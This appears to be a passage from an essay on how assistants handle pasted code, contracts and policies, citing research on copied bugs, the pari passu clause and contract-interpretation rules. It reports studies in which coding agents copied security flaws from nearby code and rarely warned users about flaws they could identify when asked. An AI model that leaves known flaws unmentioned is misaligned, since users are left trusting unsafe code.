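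The most copied snippet in Baltes and Diehl's study turns a number of bytes into something readable, such as "123.5 MB". Its author tells its story in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (Lundblad, 2019). In 2010 he was "code golfing" (competing to write very short code) and trying to earn reputation points on the site. Someone had already posted an answer that tried each unit in turn. Lundblad saw that he could calculate the unit with logarithms instead:

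1. Divide the logarithm of the number of bytes by the logarithm of 1,000.
2. Round the result down. A 1 means kilobytes, a 2 means megabytes, and so on.
3. Divide the number of bytes by the size of that unit, and round to one decimal place.

For 999,999 bytes, the first step gives slightly less than 2, so the code chooses kilobytes. The third step then rounds 999.999 up, so the result is "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB".

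Thousands of copies of the snippet were on GitHub by 2019, and one was in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, until its maintainers removed it after someone asked about its licence. Comparing the snippet with the other answers to the same question wouldn't have exposed the bug, because all 22 answers had some form of it.

Someone who pastes the snippet wants readable file sizes and probably doesn't care about the logarithms, which Lundblad used to beat the other answer. She may not care about the rounding error that produces "1000.0 kB" either, but an assistant can correct it without changing anything else she is likely to want. Lundblad himself wouldn't put even his corrected version into a finished product, because it is so hard to read.

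### Whether models repeat the flaws

The experiment in *Coding in a Bubble?* comes closest to testing a pasted snippet. Zhang and colleagues took working Python classes and had language models rewrite small parts without seeing the rest. This produced 3,683 bugs in code that looked sensible by itself but was wrong for its class. They then gave four models the requirement, the faulty code and the surrounding class, and asked them to adapt the code.

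The best model, Kimi-K2, produced working code 55.9 percent of the time and fixed 52.5 percent of the bugs. Logic bugs, such as a wrong constant or condition, were the hardest to fix, and no model fixed more than about 27 percent of them on average. The model had copied the flaw unchanged in nearly 60 percent of the 1,250 failures that the researchers examined.

When the researchers replaced the wrong parts with blanks, the models got about 72 percent of them right, compared with 50 to 55 percent when the wrong code was left in. The blanks helped partly by showing where to look. But the models could evidently work out many of the right values, and were less likely to do so when the code already contained a plausible wrong one.

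Such bugs are harder for a model to detect when the reused code is consistent with itself, as one example shows. A card game needed four random numbers, but the reused code generated five and then checked that there were five. The models left it alone. When the code generated three numbers and checked for five, the models fixed the contradiction.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger. But Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that current agents still copy security flaws from nearby code. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project contained a safety check and one where it didn't. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger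 the flaw.

All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions fell from 91 to 42 percent. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application that didn't depend on the existing ones. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

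When asked to review their own insecure code, three of the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases on average. But without being asked, the agents rarely warned the user in their final messages. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A user who pastes in a flawed snippet therefore can't assume it is safe because the assistant gave no warning, and may learn more by asking the assistant to check the result for bugs.

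Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Telling them to follow the project's style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings to 39–55 points, while telling them to be careful with existing code or to follow good security practice narrowed it to 11–32 points. In the web applications, the warning about existing code also made secure examples less helpful to the agents, so they seem to have relied less on all of the code instead of picking out the insecure parts.

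The agents in this study found the flawed code themselves. The effect could be larger when a user pastes code and asks for a working version, because the user has given the assistant a stronger reason to follow that code. It could also be smaller, because the assistant has only a few lines to examine and the user has drawn attention to them.

Some experiments find that bad examples do little or no harm. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, showed models 200 functions in either their vulnerable or their repaired form. About 45 percent of the resulting code was vulnerable at baseline, and seeing the vulnerable form didn't raise the rate. Sun and colleagues also found little effect when nearby code contained kinds of flaws that couldn't occur in the new task. A bad example may therefore matter mostly when the model can reuse it directly, and people normally paste snippets for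 that purpose.

Models can also reproduce a bug that isn't in their prompt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven older models only the code that came before a line with a known historical bug. On average, 44 percent of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical bug, which they had probably seen in training. An assistant may therefore put back a flaw that someone has removed from a snippet.

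Commenting out a bad line is not enough either. In *Comment Traps* (2025), faulty code inside comments led GitHub Copilot and Cursor to write more faulty code. Telling them to ignore the comments reduced the defects by at most 21.84 percent.

### Old calls and borrowed style

The clearest figures on outdated library calls come from much older models. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, on completing functions from real projects, given only the lines before the call. Among completions that used either the outdated call or its replacement, the models chose the outdated one 70 to 90 percent of the time when the original function had used it, and 9 to 18 percent of the time when the original had used the replacement. So the surrounding code was enough to bring back the outdated call.

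Today's agents can run the code and read the error message, which should help when a library has removed a function. It helps less when the old function still works and the library's maintainers only advise against using it.

Agents also copy the conventions of nearby code. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), four agents added features to four open-source projects. All 945 successful solutions that the researchers could classify handled errors the way the local code did, and 355 of 417 followed the local format for a server's replies. A written rule in the project's instruction file could change this.

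An agent that adapts a snippet to an existing project will probably make the snippet's error handling match the surrounding code. Users usually want this, but a snippet for taking payments may handle errors differently for good reason, such as to avoid charging a customer twice.

### A script for the shop's orders

In an invented example, the baker wants a spreadsheet of her online orders. She finds this Python code on a forum, pastes it into an assistant that can run code on her computer, and types "make this work for my shop's orders":

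```python
orders = pd.DataFrame()
for page in range(1, 6):
    reply = requests.get(test_server + "/orders",
                         params={"page": page},
                         timeout=30, verify=False)
    orders = orders.append(reply.json(), ignore_index=True)
orders.to_csv("/home/dan/orders.csv")
```

The code downloads five pages of orders, adds each page to a table and saves the table as a file. It stops waiting for a page if the server sends nothing for 30 seconds. The setting verify=False turns off the certificate check, as the most copied of the insecure Android snippets did.

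The assistant should turn the certificate check back on and tell the baker it did so. The name "test_server" suggests that the author turned the check off because test servers often use homemade certificates that would fail it. The baker's shop is on the public internet, and her orders contain customers' names and addresses. With the check off, someone on the same network could pose as the shop and collect any password the script sends.

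The assistant can test whether she needs verify=False by turning the certificate check on and requesting one page. If the request succeeds, she doesn't need the line. If it fails, the assistant should tell her why instead of quietly turning the check off again. Her certificate may have expired, which she would want to know. If she uses a homemade certificate on purpose, the assistant can set the script to accept that one and still reject others.

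**The assistant should keep the 30-second timeout.** The author probably picked a round number, but it does no harm in a script that the baker runs once a week. Deleting it could leave the script waiting forever, because the requests library has no time limit unless the programmer sets one. The assistant would have a reason to change the number if her server needed 40 seconds in the trial, or if the code ran while customers waited at the checkout. Otherwise, it doesn't need to mention the timeout.

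The assistant should replace the old call to append, a function that pandas, the library that handles the table, removed in version 2.0. It doesn't have to look up which version she has, because another function, concat, does the same job in both old and new versions. Installing an old version of pandas would also make the line run, but it might break her other programs. She asked for a working script and is unlikely to care which function adds the rows, so a comment in the code is enough to tell her about the change.

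Two other details need changing. The script stops after five pages, which may have been all that the author's test server had. If the shop has eight pages of orders, the baker gets a spreadsheet with three pages missing and no error message. Her phrase "my shop's orders" suggests she wants all of them, so the assistant should make the script continue until it reaches an empty page, and tell her about the change. The problem with Dan's folder is easier to notice, because the folder doesn't exist on her computer and the script fails when it tries to save the file there. The assistant should use one of her own folders and tell her where the file is.

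The whole explanation could be three sentences: "I turned the certificate check back on, because the orders contain customers' details. The original stopped after five pages, so I changed it to fetch every order. The spreadsheet is in your Documents folder."

### A date that looks like a mistake

Suppose the baker copies a second script from her courier company's help pages. The script sends the day's orders to the courier's system and sets the delivery date to 1 January 1900 for every order that a customer will collect in person. She asks the assistant to add a field for gift messages. The assistant adds the field, notices the date, takes it for a leftover and replaces it with a blank.

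The script still runs, but the courier's system skips orders dated 1900 and treats a blank date as today, so a van arrives for a dozen loaves whose buyers are already on their way to the shop. The baker was relying on the line about the date without ever having read it.

The date deserved more caution than the 30-second timeout. A programmer can type 30 without much thought, but 1900 can't be the real date of a bread delivery, so the value was probably a signal. It also came from the company whose system reads it, whereas Dan's settings came from a stranger with a different server. Before changing the date, the assistant could have searched for it in the courier's help pages. If it found nothing, it could have left the line alone and mentioned the odd date.

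In one special case, Lundblad's corrected snippet subtracts 51 from a threshold. This corrects a rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, though the number looks arbitrary. An assistant that removed the subtraction to tidy the code would make the answer wrong again for a handful of sizes around a billion gigabytes. Few people have files that big, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the mistake.

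Models sometimes change more code than they need to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put bugs into 400 short programs, so that they knew the smallest repair for each. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often rewrote more than that. An instruction to preserve the original code cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, measured as a normalised count of changed characters or tokens. Slightly more of the repairs also worked. Models may be more likely to over-edit code that another AI system wrote. In *CROCODIL* (2026), four open-weight models edited their own code up to 14 percent less than other models' code.

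The evidence from larger projects is more mixed. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) analysed 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models. On one set of tasks, the agents changed more lines than human developers, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. On that set, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers. On the other set, most of the extra edits were to the code itself.

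Neither kind of count shows whether an assistant can recognise an odd line that matters. *RepoClean* (2026) comes closer by restoring deleted code to newer versions of real projects and asking agents to remove what was obsolete while keeping everything that still had a use. Agents sometimes misjudged which code to keep, and the tests they wrote could reinforce the mistake. The baker's assistant might likewise write a passing test that expects a blank delivery date.

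## Pasted contracts, policies and other standard legal text

An assistant can often test a doubtful line of code by running the program, but it can't test a contract clause that way. The clause may have no visible effect for years, until someone stops paying and lawyers examine the wording. Asking the drafters may not help, because lawyers sometimes reuse clauses whose purpose they can't explain.

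### A clause without an agreed purpose

The best-known example is the pari passu clause, which appears in almost every modern government bond. "Pari passu" is Latin for "in equal step". In a typical version, the bonds "rank, and will rank, equally (or Pari Passu) in right of payment" with the government's other foreign debt that is unsecured, meaning not backed by specific assets.

In a loan to a company, this wording is understood to mean that if the company goes bankrupt, lenders who rank pari passu share what is left in proportion to what each is owed. But nobody can liquidate a country, so it is unclear what the clause adds to a loan to a government.

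In 2000 a hedge fund called Elliott Associates used the equal-ranking clause against Peru. Peru had agreed with some of its creditors to restructure its debts, but Elliott had refused to take part. When Peru was about to pay the creditors who had agreed, Elliott told a court in Brussels that the clause barred Peru from paying them without paying Elliott in proportion. The court heard only Elliott's side and blocked the payment, and Peru settled. Most lawyers in the market believed the court had misread the clause, but they kept using it in new bonds.

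Gulati and Scott asked lawyers why they kept the clause, in interviews for *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2012). According to the book's first chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, the vast majority thought the clause made little or no sense for governments but were unwilling to change it. Some feared that changing it would lead courts to apply Elliott's reading to every older contract with the original wording. Others thought the bond market would penalise unfamiliar wording. A lawyer can therefore have a sensible reason to keep a line without knowing what it is for.

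The two dozen or so most senior lawyers mostly answered with stories about where the clause came from, although nobody had asked them that. *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* (Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, 2010) describes five such stories. In the most popular one, the clause was meant to stop governments from setting aside particular revenues, such as customs duties, for favoured lenders. In the next, lawyers copied it by mistake from company bonds in the late 1980s and kept copying it.

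They then checked the stories against more than 1,300 bond issues from 1823 to 2010, and the evidence contradicted the copying story. None of the 11 unsecured bonds in the sample from the 1940s and 1950s had the clause, but 93 percent of those from the 1960s did, long before the supposed mistake. From 2000 on, the figure was 99.6 percent.

Lawyers had also been changing the clause. Before the 1990s, almost every version covered only how the debt ranked. Later versions increasingly mentioned payment, and some added "and shall be paid as such", which supports Elliott's argument much better. So these lawyers weren't copying blindly, even though they couldn't agree on what the clause was for. The economic historian Flandreau has since argued from archives that the clause had a definite origin, in which case later drafters had forgotten it.

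### What the courts made of it

Argentina defaulted in 2001 on bonds that contained the clause. In 2005 and 2010 it offered investors new bonds, at first worth 25 to 29 cents for each dollar of the old ones. The two exchanges replaced over 91 percent of the debt, but NML Capital and some other investors refused the offers. Argentina paid the new bonds on time, paid the holdouts nothing, and passed a law that barred the government from settling with them.

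The holdouts sued in New York. Argentina argued that lawyers had understood the clause for over 50 years to be only about legal rank, but it also wrote in its own brief that "no one knows what the clause really means". Judge Parker (2012), in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina*, quoted this admission and rejected the argument. He reasoned that each of the clause's two sentences must have its own effect. The first barred Argentina from issuing debt that ranked above the bonds. Under the second, its payment obligations on the bonds "shall at all times rank at least equally" with its other foreign debt, so he read it as barring Argentina from paying other bonds while leaving these unpaid.

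Grice described this inference, but it is weaker here because the second sentence may be there only because it was in an earlier contract. Still, the investors had bought bonds containing those words and couldn't know what the drafters had meant. Parker also found that Argentina had broken the clause even on Argentina's narrower reading, because its laws kept the holdouts from enforcing their claims in its courts.

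The lower court had ordered Argentina to pay the holdouts the same fraction of what it owed them as it paid the other investors, and Parker couldn't tell what total the fraction was measured against. Suppose Argentina owed $100,000 in interest on the new bonds and paid all of it. If the total was the interest due, Argentina had paid 100 percent and would owe the holdouts 100 percent of their claims, about $1.33 billion. If the total was everything outstanding on the new bonds, and the $100,000 was 1 percent of that, it would owe them 1 percent, about $13 million.

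The appeals court upheld a revised order in 2013. Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit Rules Against Argentina, Grants Stay for Certiorari Petition* points out that the court ruled only on this clause and Argentina's extraordinary conduct, and left open what other pari passu clauses mean. The holdouts eventually won a settlement worth billions of dollars.

Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, found that drafters made no meaningful revisions until late 2014, about three years after the first New York ruling. In the meantime, governments issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the old wording. Parker, and perhaps some drafters, thought the danger was small because nearly all New York bonds since 2005 let a large majority of investors bind the rest.

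### How legal wording loses its meaning

Choi and colleagues call a clause like this a "black hole". People repeat it by rote until nobody remembers its purpose, and small variations then appear because nobody can tell which ones matter. Eventually someone persuades a court that one of the variations means something that parties in the market never intended.

A standard clause may be less likely to become a "contractual black hole", a clause copied so often that its meaning is lost, when an organisation maintains it. Drahozal (2024), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, argues that organisations that publish standard clauses for others to use, such as arbitration institutions, are more likely than law firms to revise a clause after a court misinterprets it. If so, an assistant has more reason to trust the exact wording of a clause from such an organisation than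 one from an old contract.

The same process affects ordinary clauses. Many contracts are "governed, construed, and interpreted" under the law of New York, where "governed" would do. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2020), in *Are M&A Lawyers Really Better Than Other Transactional Lawyers at Contract Drafting?*, counted such leftovers in four kinds of deal. They also checked for a useful addition that applies the chosen law to related claims such as fraud. Lawyers for private equity mergers were the quickest to adopt it, though only half of their contracts had it by 2020. Their contracts also had the most leftovers, probably because the lawyers copied the new words along with the old ones around them.

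Merger lawyers who heard these results weren't surprised. They said that anyone who deletes a word has to explain the deletion to the other side, which nobody wants to do when a deal has to close quickly. They also knew that clever litigators sometimes find an unexpected meaning in surplus words.

Some odd wording is deliberate. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes seventeen changes to standard bond terms that made clear clauses ambiguous or altered their meaning. Some look like mistakes or careless borrowing from corporate bonds. Many others seem to be the work of governments' lawyers, who changed the wording to favor their clients if they failed to pay. Whoever drafted a contract that the baker copies may also have been working for the other side.

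### How much legal text is copied

The best figures come from merger agreements, because American public companies have to publish them. Anderson and Manns (2016), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, compared 12,407 agreements word for word and found that most were clearly based on an earlier agreement. The earlier agreement was typically just over a year old. In 67 percent of cases it came from another industry, although banks mostly copied from other banks.

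Lawyers then edited the copied text heavily. A typical agreement had about 27,000 words and differed from the one it was copied from by nearly 22,000 insertions and deletions. After ten rounds of copying, an agreement was barely more similar to its ancestor than to a random agreement. Yet lawyers left in details that belonged only to the earlier deal. Even professionals who rewrite half a document can overlook text they inherited, although edits to one part of a text are normally good evidence that someone read the lines nearby.

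Lawyers also add more than they remove. *Merger Agreements are Too Long* (2025) looks at the events, such as a general recession, that don't entitle a buyer to withdraw. A 2009 study counted five customary exceptions of this kind, and by 2024 the number had more than tripled, with little evidence that anyone relies on them.

Estimates of how many privacy policies are based on templates vary widely. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) compared policies for iPhone apps with 15 templates, sentence by sentence, and concluded that 65 percent of apps potentially used one. *Is It a Trap?* (2023) looked for the output of ten online policy generators among 46,472 policies from Google's app store. Telltale keywords identified 6.6 percent of the policies, overall similarity identified 18.1 percent, and 4.4 percent met both tests, so about 20 percent met at least one. The first study probably counts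 some ordinary legal phrases as copying, while the second misses templates from other sources.

Apps can share a privacy policy without one developer copying another's. *PrivPRISM* (2026) found only 3,400 different privacy policies among 7,770 popular mobile games, but large developers often use one policy of their own for many apps, as *PrivSTRUCT* (2026) observes. Policies that differ only in the organisation's name are better evidence of a shared template. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) cites research that attributes most Jaccard similarities above 0.7 to such policies.

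### Wording to keep and wording to replace

An assistant can't safely rewrite all copied legal text in plain language. Some phrases have to stay exactly as they are, because courts have settled what they mean and new wording would reopen the question.

"Pari passu" is such a phrase when the borrower is a company. Suppose the baker's company has borrowed €60,000 from one investor and €40,000 from another, and both loans are unsecured and rank pari passu. If the company fails with €50,000 left for these two lenders, they get €30,000 and €20,000. Now suppose an assistant replaces the Latin with the more readable "we will treat all our lenders equally". The smaller lender could argue that each should get €25,000. Either lender could also argue that the company may not repay one of them early while it is still in business.

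If someone doesn't know the phrase, the assistant can still leave it in the contract and explain it in the reply, where a loose paraphrase does much less harm.

A governing-law clause is often left over from the source contract. If the baker copies a contract from an American software company, her agreement with a local café may be "governed, construed, and interpreted" under the law of Delaware. Neither business has any connection with Delaware, so the clause would make a small dispute slower and more expensive. The assistant has good reason to question the choice of Delaware, but it can leave "construed" and "interpreted" alone because removing them would barely help the baker.

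But parties sometimes choose a distant law on purpose. Argentina's bonds were under New York law because foreign investors wanted to be able to sue there. The assistant therefore needs to know who the parties are and where they do business before it can tell whether the choice of law is deliberate or left over from the copied text.

### "Adapt this contract"

Suppose the baker finds a supply agreement online, pastes it into an assistant and types "adapt this for my bakery, I'm supplying three cafés". A hotel chain's lawyers wrote the agreement for the chain's purchases of kitchen equipment. It gives the buyer ten days to inspect each delivery, during which the buyer may reject it.

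An assistant that follows the request literally changes only the names, the addresses and the goods. Ten days to reject a delivery makes sense for an oven, which someone has to install and test, but it would let a café sell most of its bread, wait a week and reject what has gone stale. The agreement also favours the buyer throughout, because the hotel was buying, whereas the baker is selling. Merger lawyers are careful about which side an earlier agreement favours. In Anderson and Manns's data, when the buyer's law firm had also worked on the earlier deal, it had represented the buyer there about nine times out of ten.

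Anderson and Manns explain that names and dates are easy to spot, but other terms look generic even though they were written for one particular deal. The ten-day limit is one of these, because nothing in its wording connects it to ovens. If the baker and a café later agree by email on same-day inspection, legal rules that rank individually written terms above standard ones may protect her, but she would be better off with a correct contract from the start.

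Rewriting a contract freely can make it contradict itself, for example if the assistant shortens the inspection period in one clause but misses a reference to ten days in another. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tested models on contracts with deliberately inserted legal flaws. It reports fundamental gaps in the models' legal reasoning and concludes that a qualified person has to review their work when the stakes are high. Newer models are considerably stronger, so the gaps may have narrowed, but the study is still a reason to check a contract for contradictions after adapting it.

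Small changes can also slip past an automatic check. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that helps companies handle proposed revisions to contracts. The system performed well overall but had trouble with details such as a larger budget or a later deadline. It also ignored who the other party was, although one supplier may accept a revision that another would refuse. The baker's ten days is a similar detail, because its effect depends on what she sells and which side of the contract she is on.

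Tests of fluency would miss such mistakes, because the ten-day clause is well written. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) proposes evaluating model-generated clauses by the risks they create, which is closer to what the baker needs.

### "Summarise this contract"

A user who asks for a summary of a contract probably won't read the original and may act on the summary alone. Summarizing may therefore not be safer than editing, even though it leaves the contract unchanged.

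A clause can mislead when a definition elsewhere changes its meaning. In Argentina's bonds, "External Indebtedness" covered only debt payable in a currency other than Argentina's own. Summarizing it as "money owed to foreigners" would be wrong, because the definition could include a dollar loan from a bank in Buenos Aires but not a peso loan from a bank in Madrid. The assistant has to look up the definition before it paraphrases the term.

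A summary can also make an obscure clause seem clear. An assistant that summarised the pari passu clause as "all investors will be treated equally" would hide a dispute that cost Argentina billions. The assistant could more accurately write that the bonds rank equally with other foreign debt and that lawyers have disagreed about whether the clause covers payments.

Omissions are harder for the user to notice. *ContractEval* (2025) tested how well 19 models find clauses in commercial contracts that matter for 41 kinds of legal risk. It also measured how often a model says there is no related clause when there is one, which it calls "laziness". If the baker asks whether her flour contract renews automatically and the assistant wrongly says it doesn't, she may pay for another year of flour. The proprietary models were correct more often than the open ones, but all the models tested date from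 2025 or earlier.

An accurate summary of a privacy policy can still be false about the business. Suppose the baker copied her policy from a template and asks for a short version for customers. The assistant can summarise only what the template's author expected an app to collect. *Honesty is the Best Policy* suggests that templates may be one reason apps' policies disagree with the data practices their developers declare in the app store.

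*PrivPRISM* measures one part of this disagreement:

> policy compliance = declared kinds of data that the policy also mentions / all declared kinds of data

If the declaration for the baker's ordering app lists five kinds of data (names, email addresses, locations, payment details and past orders) and the copied policy mentions only the first two, the result is 2/5, or 0.4. An assistant with access to the declaration could make this comparison before writing the summary. Otherwise, it would write a clear and friendly page that doesn't mention that the app collects customers' locations.

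### "Apply this policy to a customer"

Suppose the baker copied her returns policy from an online clothes shop. The policy lets customers return unused items in their original packaging within 30 days, except sale items. She gives it to an assistant that answers her customers' emails.

A customer writes that the birthday cake he bought at a discount has another child's name on it. An assistant that applies the policy word for word will refuse a refund, because the cake was a sale item and he has opened the box. Both rules made sense for the clothes shop, which wants to clear old stock and can resell a shirt that is still in its packaging. Neither reason applies to a cake with the wrong name on it, and in many places the law would entitle the customer to a remedy whatever the policy says about sale items.

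The next customer brings back a mouldy, unopened loaf after 29 days and asks for his money back. The baker never meant to offer refunds on old bread, but she published the policy, and he may have relied on it when he bought the loaf. If the assistant tells him that the 30 days obviously don't apply to bread, it may be denying him a refund she promised.

The baker's wishes therefore count for less here than with her article template. If she didn't want seven headings, the assistant could drop them and nobody else would mind. She can usually waive a line that protects her shop, such as the rule about sale items, because the customer won't object, but a line that protects the customer is harder to drop after the sale, even if she pasted it unread. The assistant can ask her about the mouldy loaf before it answers, and she can change the policy for the next customer.

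## Choosing whether to follow, drop, mention or ask

Courts have long had to interpret documents that were partly copied and partly written for the occasion, and some of their rules would work for the baker's template. But a judge normally reads a contract when the parties are already in dispute, whereas an assistant can ask the user what she wants before it starts, or tell her afterwards which line it dropped.

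### Legal rules for mixed documents

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an unofficial but influential summary of American contract law, gives more weight to terms that the parties negotiated separately or added themselves than to standard terms (section 203(d), which appears in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*). According to the official comment, people often misuse printed forms, so a line written in for a particular deal usually overrides the form if the two conflict.

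UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles for international commercial contracts, has a similar rule in article 2.1.21. It explains that terms the parties discussed are more likely to reflect what they intend in the given case. Copied wording comes very close to its definition of standard terms, which are terms that someone prepared in advance for repeated use and the parties didn't negotiate, whoever wrote them.

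The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-114*, part of the Uniform Commercial Code, ranks typed terms above printed ones in cheques and similar documents, and handwritten terms above both. The printing was there before the deal and the handwriting probably came last, so the ranking favours what the parties added for the occasion. The same preference makes sense in a chat message, even though pasted and typed text look alike unless the app marks what was pasted. If the baker types "under 500 words" beneath the template, that should override the consultant's 2,000. OpenAI similarly suggests placing a user's instructions above a skill's.

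Before deciding which of two lines takes priority, the assistant should check whether it can follow both. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a printed form for hiring a ship requires the vessel to take its turn in loading, and someone has written underneath that loading must be prompt. The ship has to wait its turn, but must then load quickly. When "keep it chatty" appears under the consultant's request for an expert tone, an assistant could likewise follow both by writing like a friendly baker who knows a lot about rye.

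Section 203(c) gives specific and exact terms more weight than general language, which would be a bad rule for pasted prompts. The official comment's reason is that people are likely to be paying closer attention when their language is exact. The consultant may have been, but the baker only pasted the exact terms. If she types "keep it short" below the consultant's "2,000 words", her vague phrase is better evidence of what she wants than the exact number.

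These rules help only when two lines conflict. The baker typed nothing about length, so she is more like a customer who accepts a standard form without reading it. McCoy (2025), a law professor, cites research showing that almost no consumers read online contract terms. American law generally binds customers to standard terms anyway. Section 211(3) makes an exception if the business has reason to believe that the customer would have refused to sign had she known about a particular term. Signs of this include a term that is bizarre or oppressive, removes the substance of something the parties expressly agreed to, or defeats the main purpose of the deal. The case is stronger if the customer never had a chance to read the term.

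An assistant could look for the same signs. For someone learning Linux, "do not write explanations" defeats the main purpose of the conversation. But the 2,000 words would probably survive section 211(3), because the number isn't bizarre and the baker would hardly have rejected the whole template over it. The law can afford to be strict with customers partly because the business on the other side has planned around its form. Nobody has planned around the consultant's template, so an assistant can drop a line from it on weaker evidence. (The baker's returns policy is different, because her customers may have relied on it.)

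Under UNIDROIT's rule on surprising terms, whether a term is binding also depends on who reads it. Obscure wording may bind someone in the same trade but not an outsider, and a foreign customer may escape a term that local dealers would understand. An assistant could likewise be more doubtful about a pasted line on "keyword density" when the user is a baker than when the user is a web editor. A surprising term does bind someone who expressly accepts it. Trans-Lex, a database of transnational commercial law, explains that a clause can also count as individually negotiated even if nobody altered a word, for instance because one side accepted it in return for a concession elsewhere. The baker may similarly have read the request for a list of questions, thought of her customers' allergies and kept it.

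#### When copied words keep their old meaning

Courts give more weight to the source when a legislature does the copying. When one US state copies another's statute, courts normally assume that it also adopted the meaning the first state's courts had already given the words. An old case published by Arkansas Courts concerned an 1895 law taken from one that Iowa had passed in 1880. Minnesota's highest court took the same approach to a negligence law from Wisconsin in *Olson v. Hartwig*, though it said the rule was not inflexible. The US Supreme Court declined to apply the rule in *Shannon v. United States* (1994) because Congress had departed in several significant ways from the law it copied.

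The rule makes sense if the legislators knew what they were copying. It also suits a researcher who pastes in a journal's 250-word limit, because she wants the limit to mean what the journal means by it, including how the journal counts hyphenated words. A source can help an assistant work out what an obscure line means, but it can't show whether the baker wants the line, because she never knew why the consultant wrote it.

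Section 201 of the Restatement, included in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, fits the baker's case better. If two parties understood a term differently and only one had reason to know what the other meant, the other's meaning prevails. An assistant that sees an unfilled [TOPIC] placeholder has reason to know that she may not have meant every line.

### Comparing the expected costs

These rules leave open how sure an assistant must be before it drops a line, which depends on how much harm wrongly dropping or wrongly following it would do. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) credits Zhang and Choi (2025) with applying this reasoning to clarifying questions, which are worth asking only if their expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user. OpenAI similarly wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants. Its example is an assistant that deletes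 all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop".

The same reasoning works for a copied line. Suppose there is a 0.22 probability that the baker wants 2,000 words, as calculated earlier, and assume the following values for how bad each outcome would be. Only the relative sizes of these values matter.

- Following the line if she doesn't want it costs 5, because she gets a long page that her customers won't read.
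- Losing the line if she does want it costs 8.
- Correcting a mistake costs 2, if a note has told her about it.
- A note costs 0.2, and she reads 80 percent of notes.
- Asking a question costs 1.

The table compares the word count with a contract's liability clause, which might limit what she owes if a delivery makes somebody ill. Losing that clause could do her far more harm than a badly written web page, so the second column uses 100 instead of 8 and keeps everything else the same.

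| Choice | Calculation for the word count | Word count | Liability clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow silently | 0.78 × 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Follow with a note | 0.2 + 0.78 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Drop silently | 0.22 × 8 | 1.8 | 22 |
| Drop with a note | 0.2 + 0.22 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8) | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The easiest way to handle the word count is to write a shorter page and tell the user it is shorter. The assistant should ask about the liability clause, even though she is just as likely not to want it.

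The note beats the question only narrowly. If the baker read fewer than about 73 percent of notes, asking would be cheaper. The result also depends on how likely she is to want the line. With the word count's costs, the cheapest choices are:

- below 4 percent, drop it silently
- from 4 to 25 percent, drop it with a note
- from 25 to 69 percent, ask
- from 69 to 92 percent, follow it with a note
- above 92 percent, follow it silently

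If she had typed "2,000 words" herself, the probability would be 0.88 and the assistant should write all 2,000. The note would then lower the expected loss only from 0.6 to 0.5.

The assistant should estimate the harm of a wrong guess separately for each of the template's other lines. Following the line about seven headings might do 2 units of harm if she doesn't want it, and dropping it might do 1 if she does. If there is a 10 percent chance that she wants it, the expected harm of dropping it silently is only 0.1. She can easily delete a list of questions, so including one she doesn't want might do 1 unit of harm, while leaving out one she wants might do 4. With an even chance that she wants the list, the assistant should include it without asking. She probably wanted the expert tone, and it does little harm if she didn't, so the assistant should keep that too.

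The baker would then get a fairly short page in an expert tone, with a list of questions and as many headings as the text needs. The note could read, "I kept this to about 500 words, because 2,000 seemed long for a page about one loaf. I can write the longer version if you want it."

Asking makes more sense when one answer would settle several lines. For example, "Is this page mainly for your regular customers, or to attract people searching the web?" would help with both the length and the headings. If a template contained three doubtful lines, each as important as the word count, the total burden of separate notes would be about 2.7, while that of one question about the page's purpose would still be about 1.

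Mistakes take longer to fix in some jobs than in others. An assistant can rewrite a web page in seconds, but an agent that has built a whole shop around the wrong rule may take hours to undo it. Some users are also much better at catching mistakes. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, the most common type of user was an expert who corrected the agent's work in detail while keeping the same goal. A note would probably be enough for that kind of user, but the baker may publish the page without reading to the end.

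### When models ask

Older models hardly ever asked for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. But when simply given a question, they typically answered it more than 95 percent of the time, and even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so for at most about 5 percent of ambiguous questions. Adding documents with relevant information made the models ask even less. A long template might have the same effect by making a request look complete, though the experiment didn't test templates.

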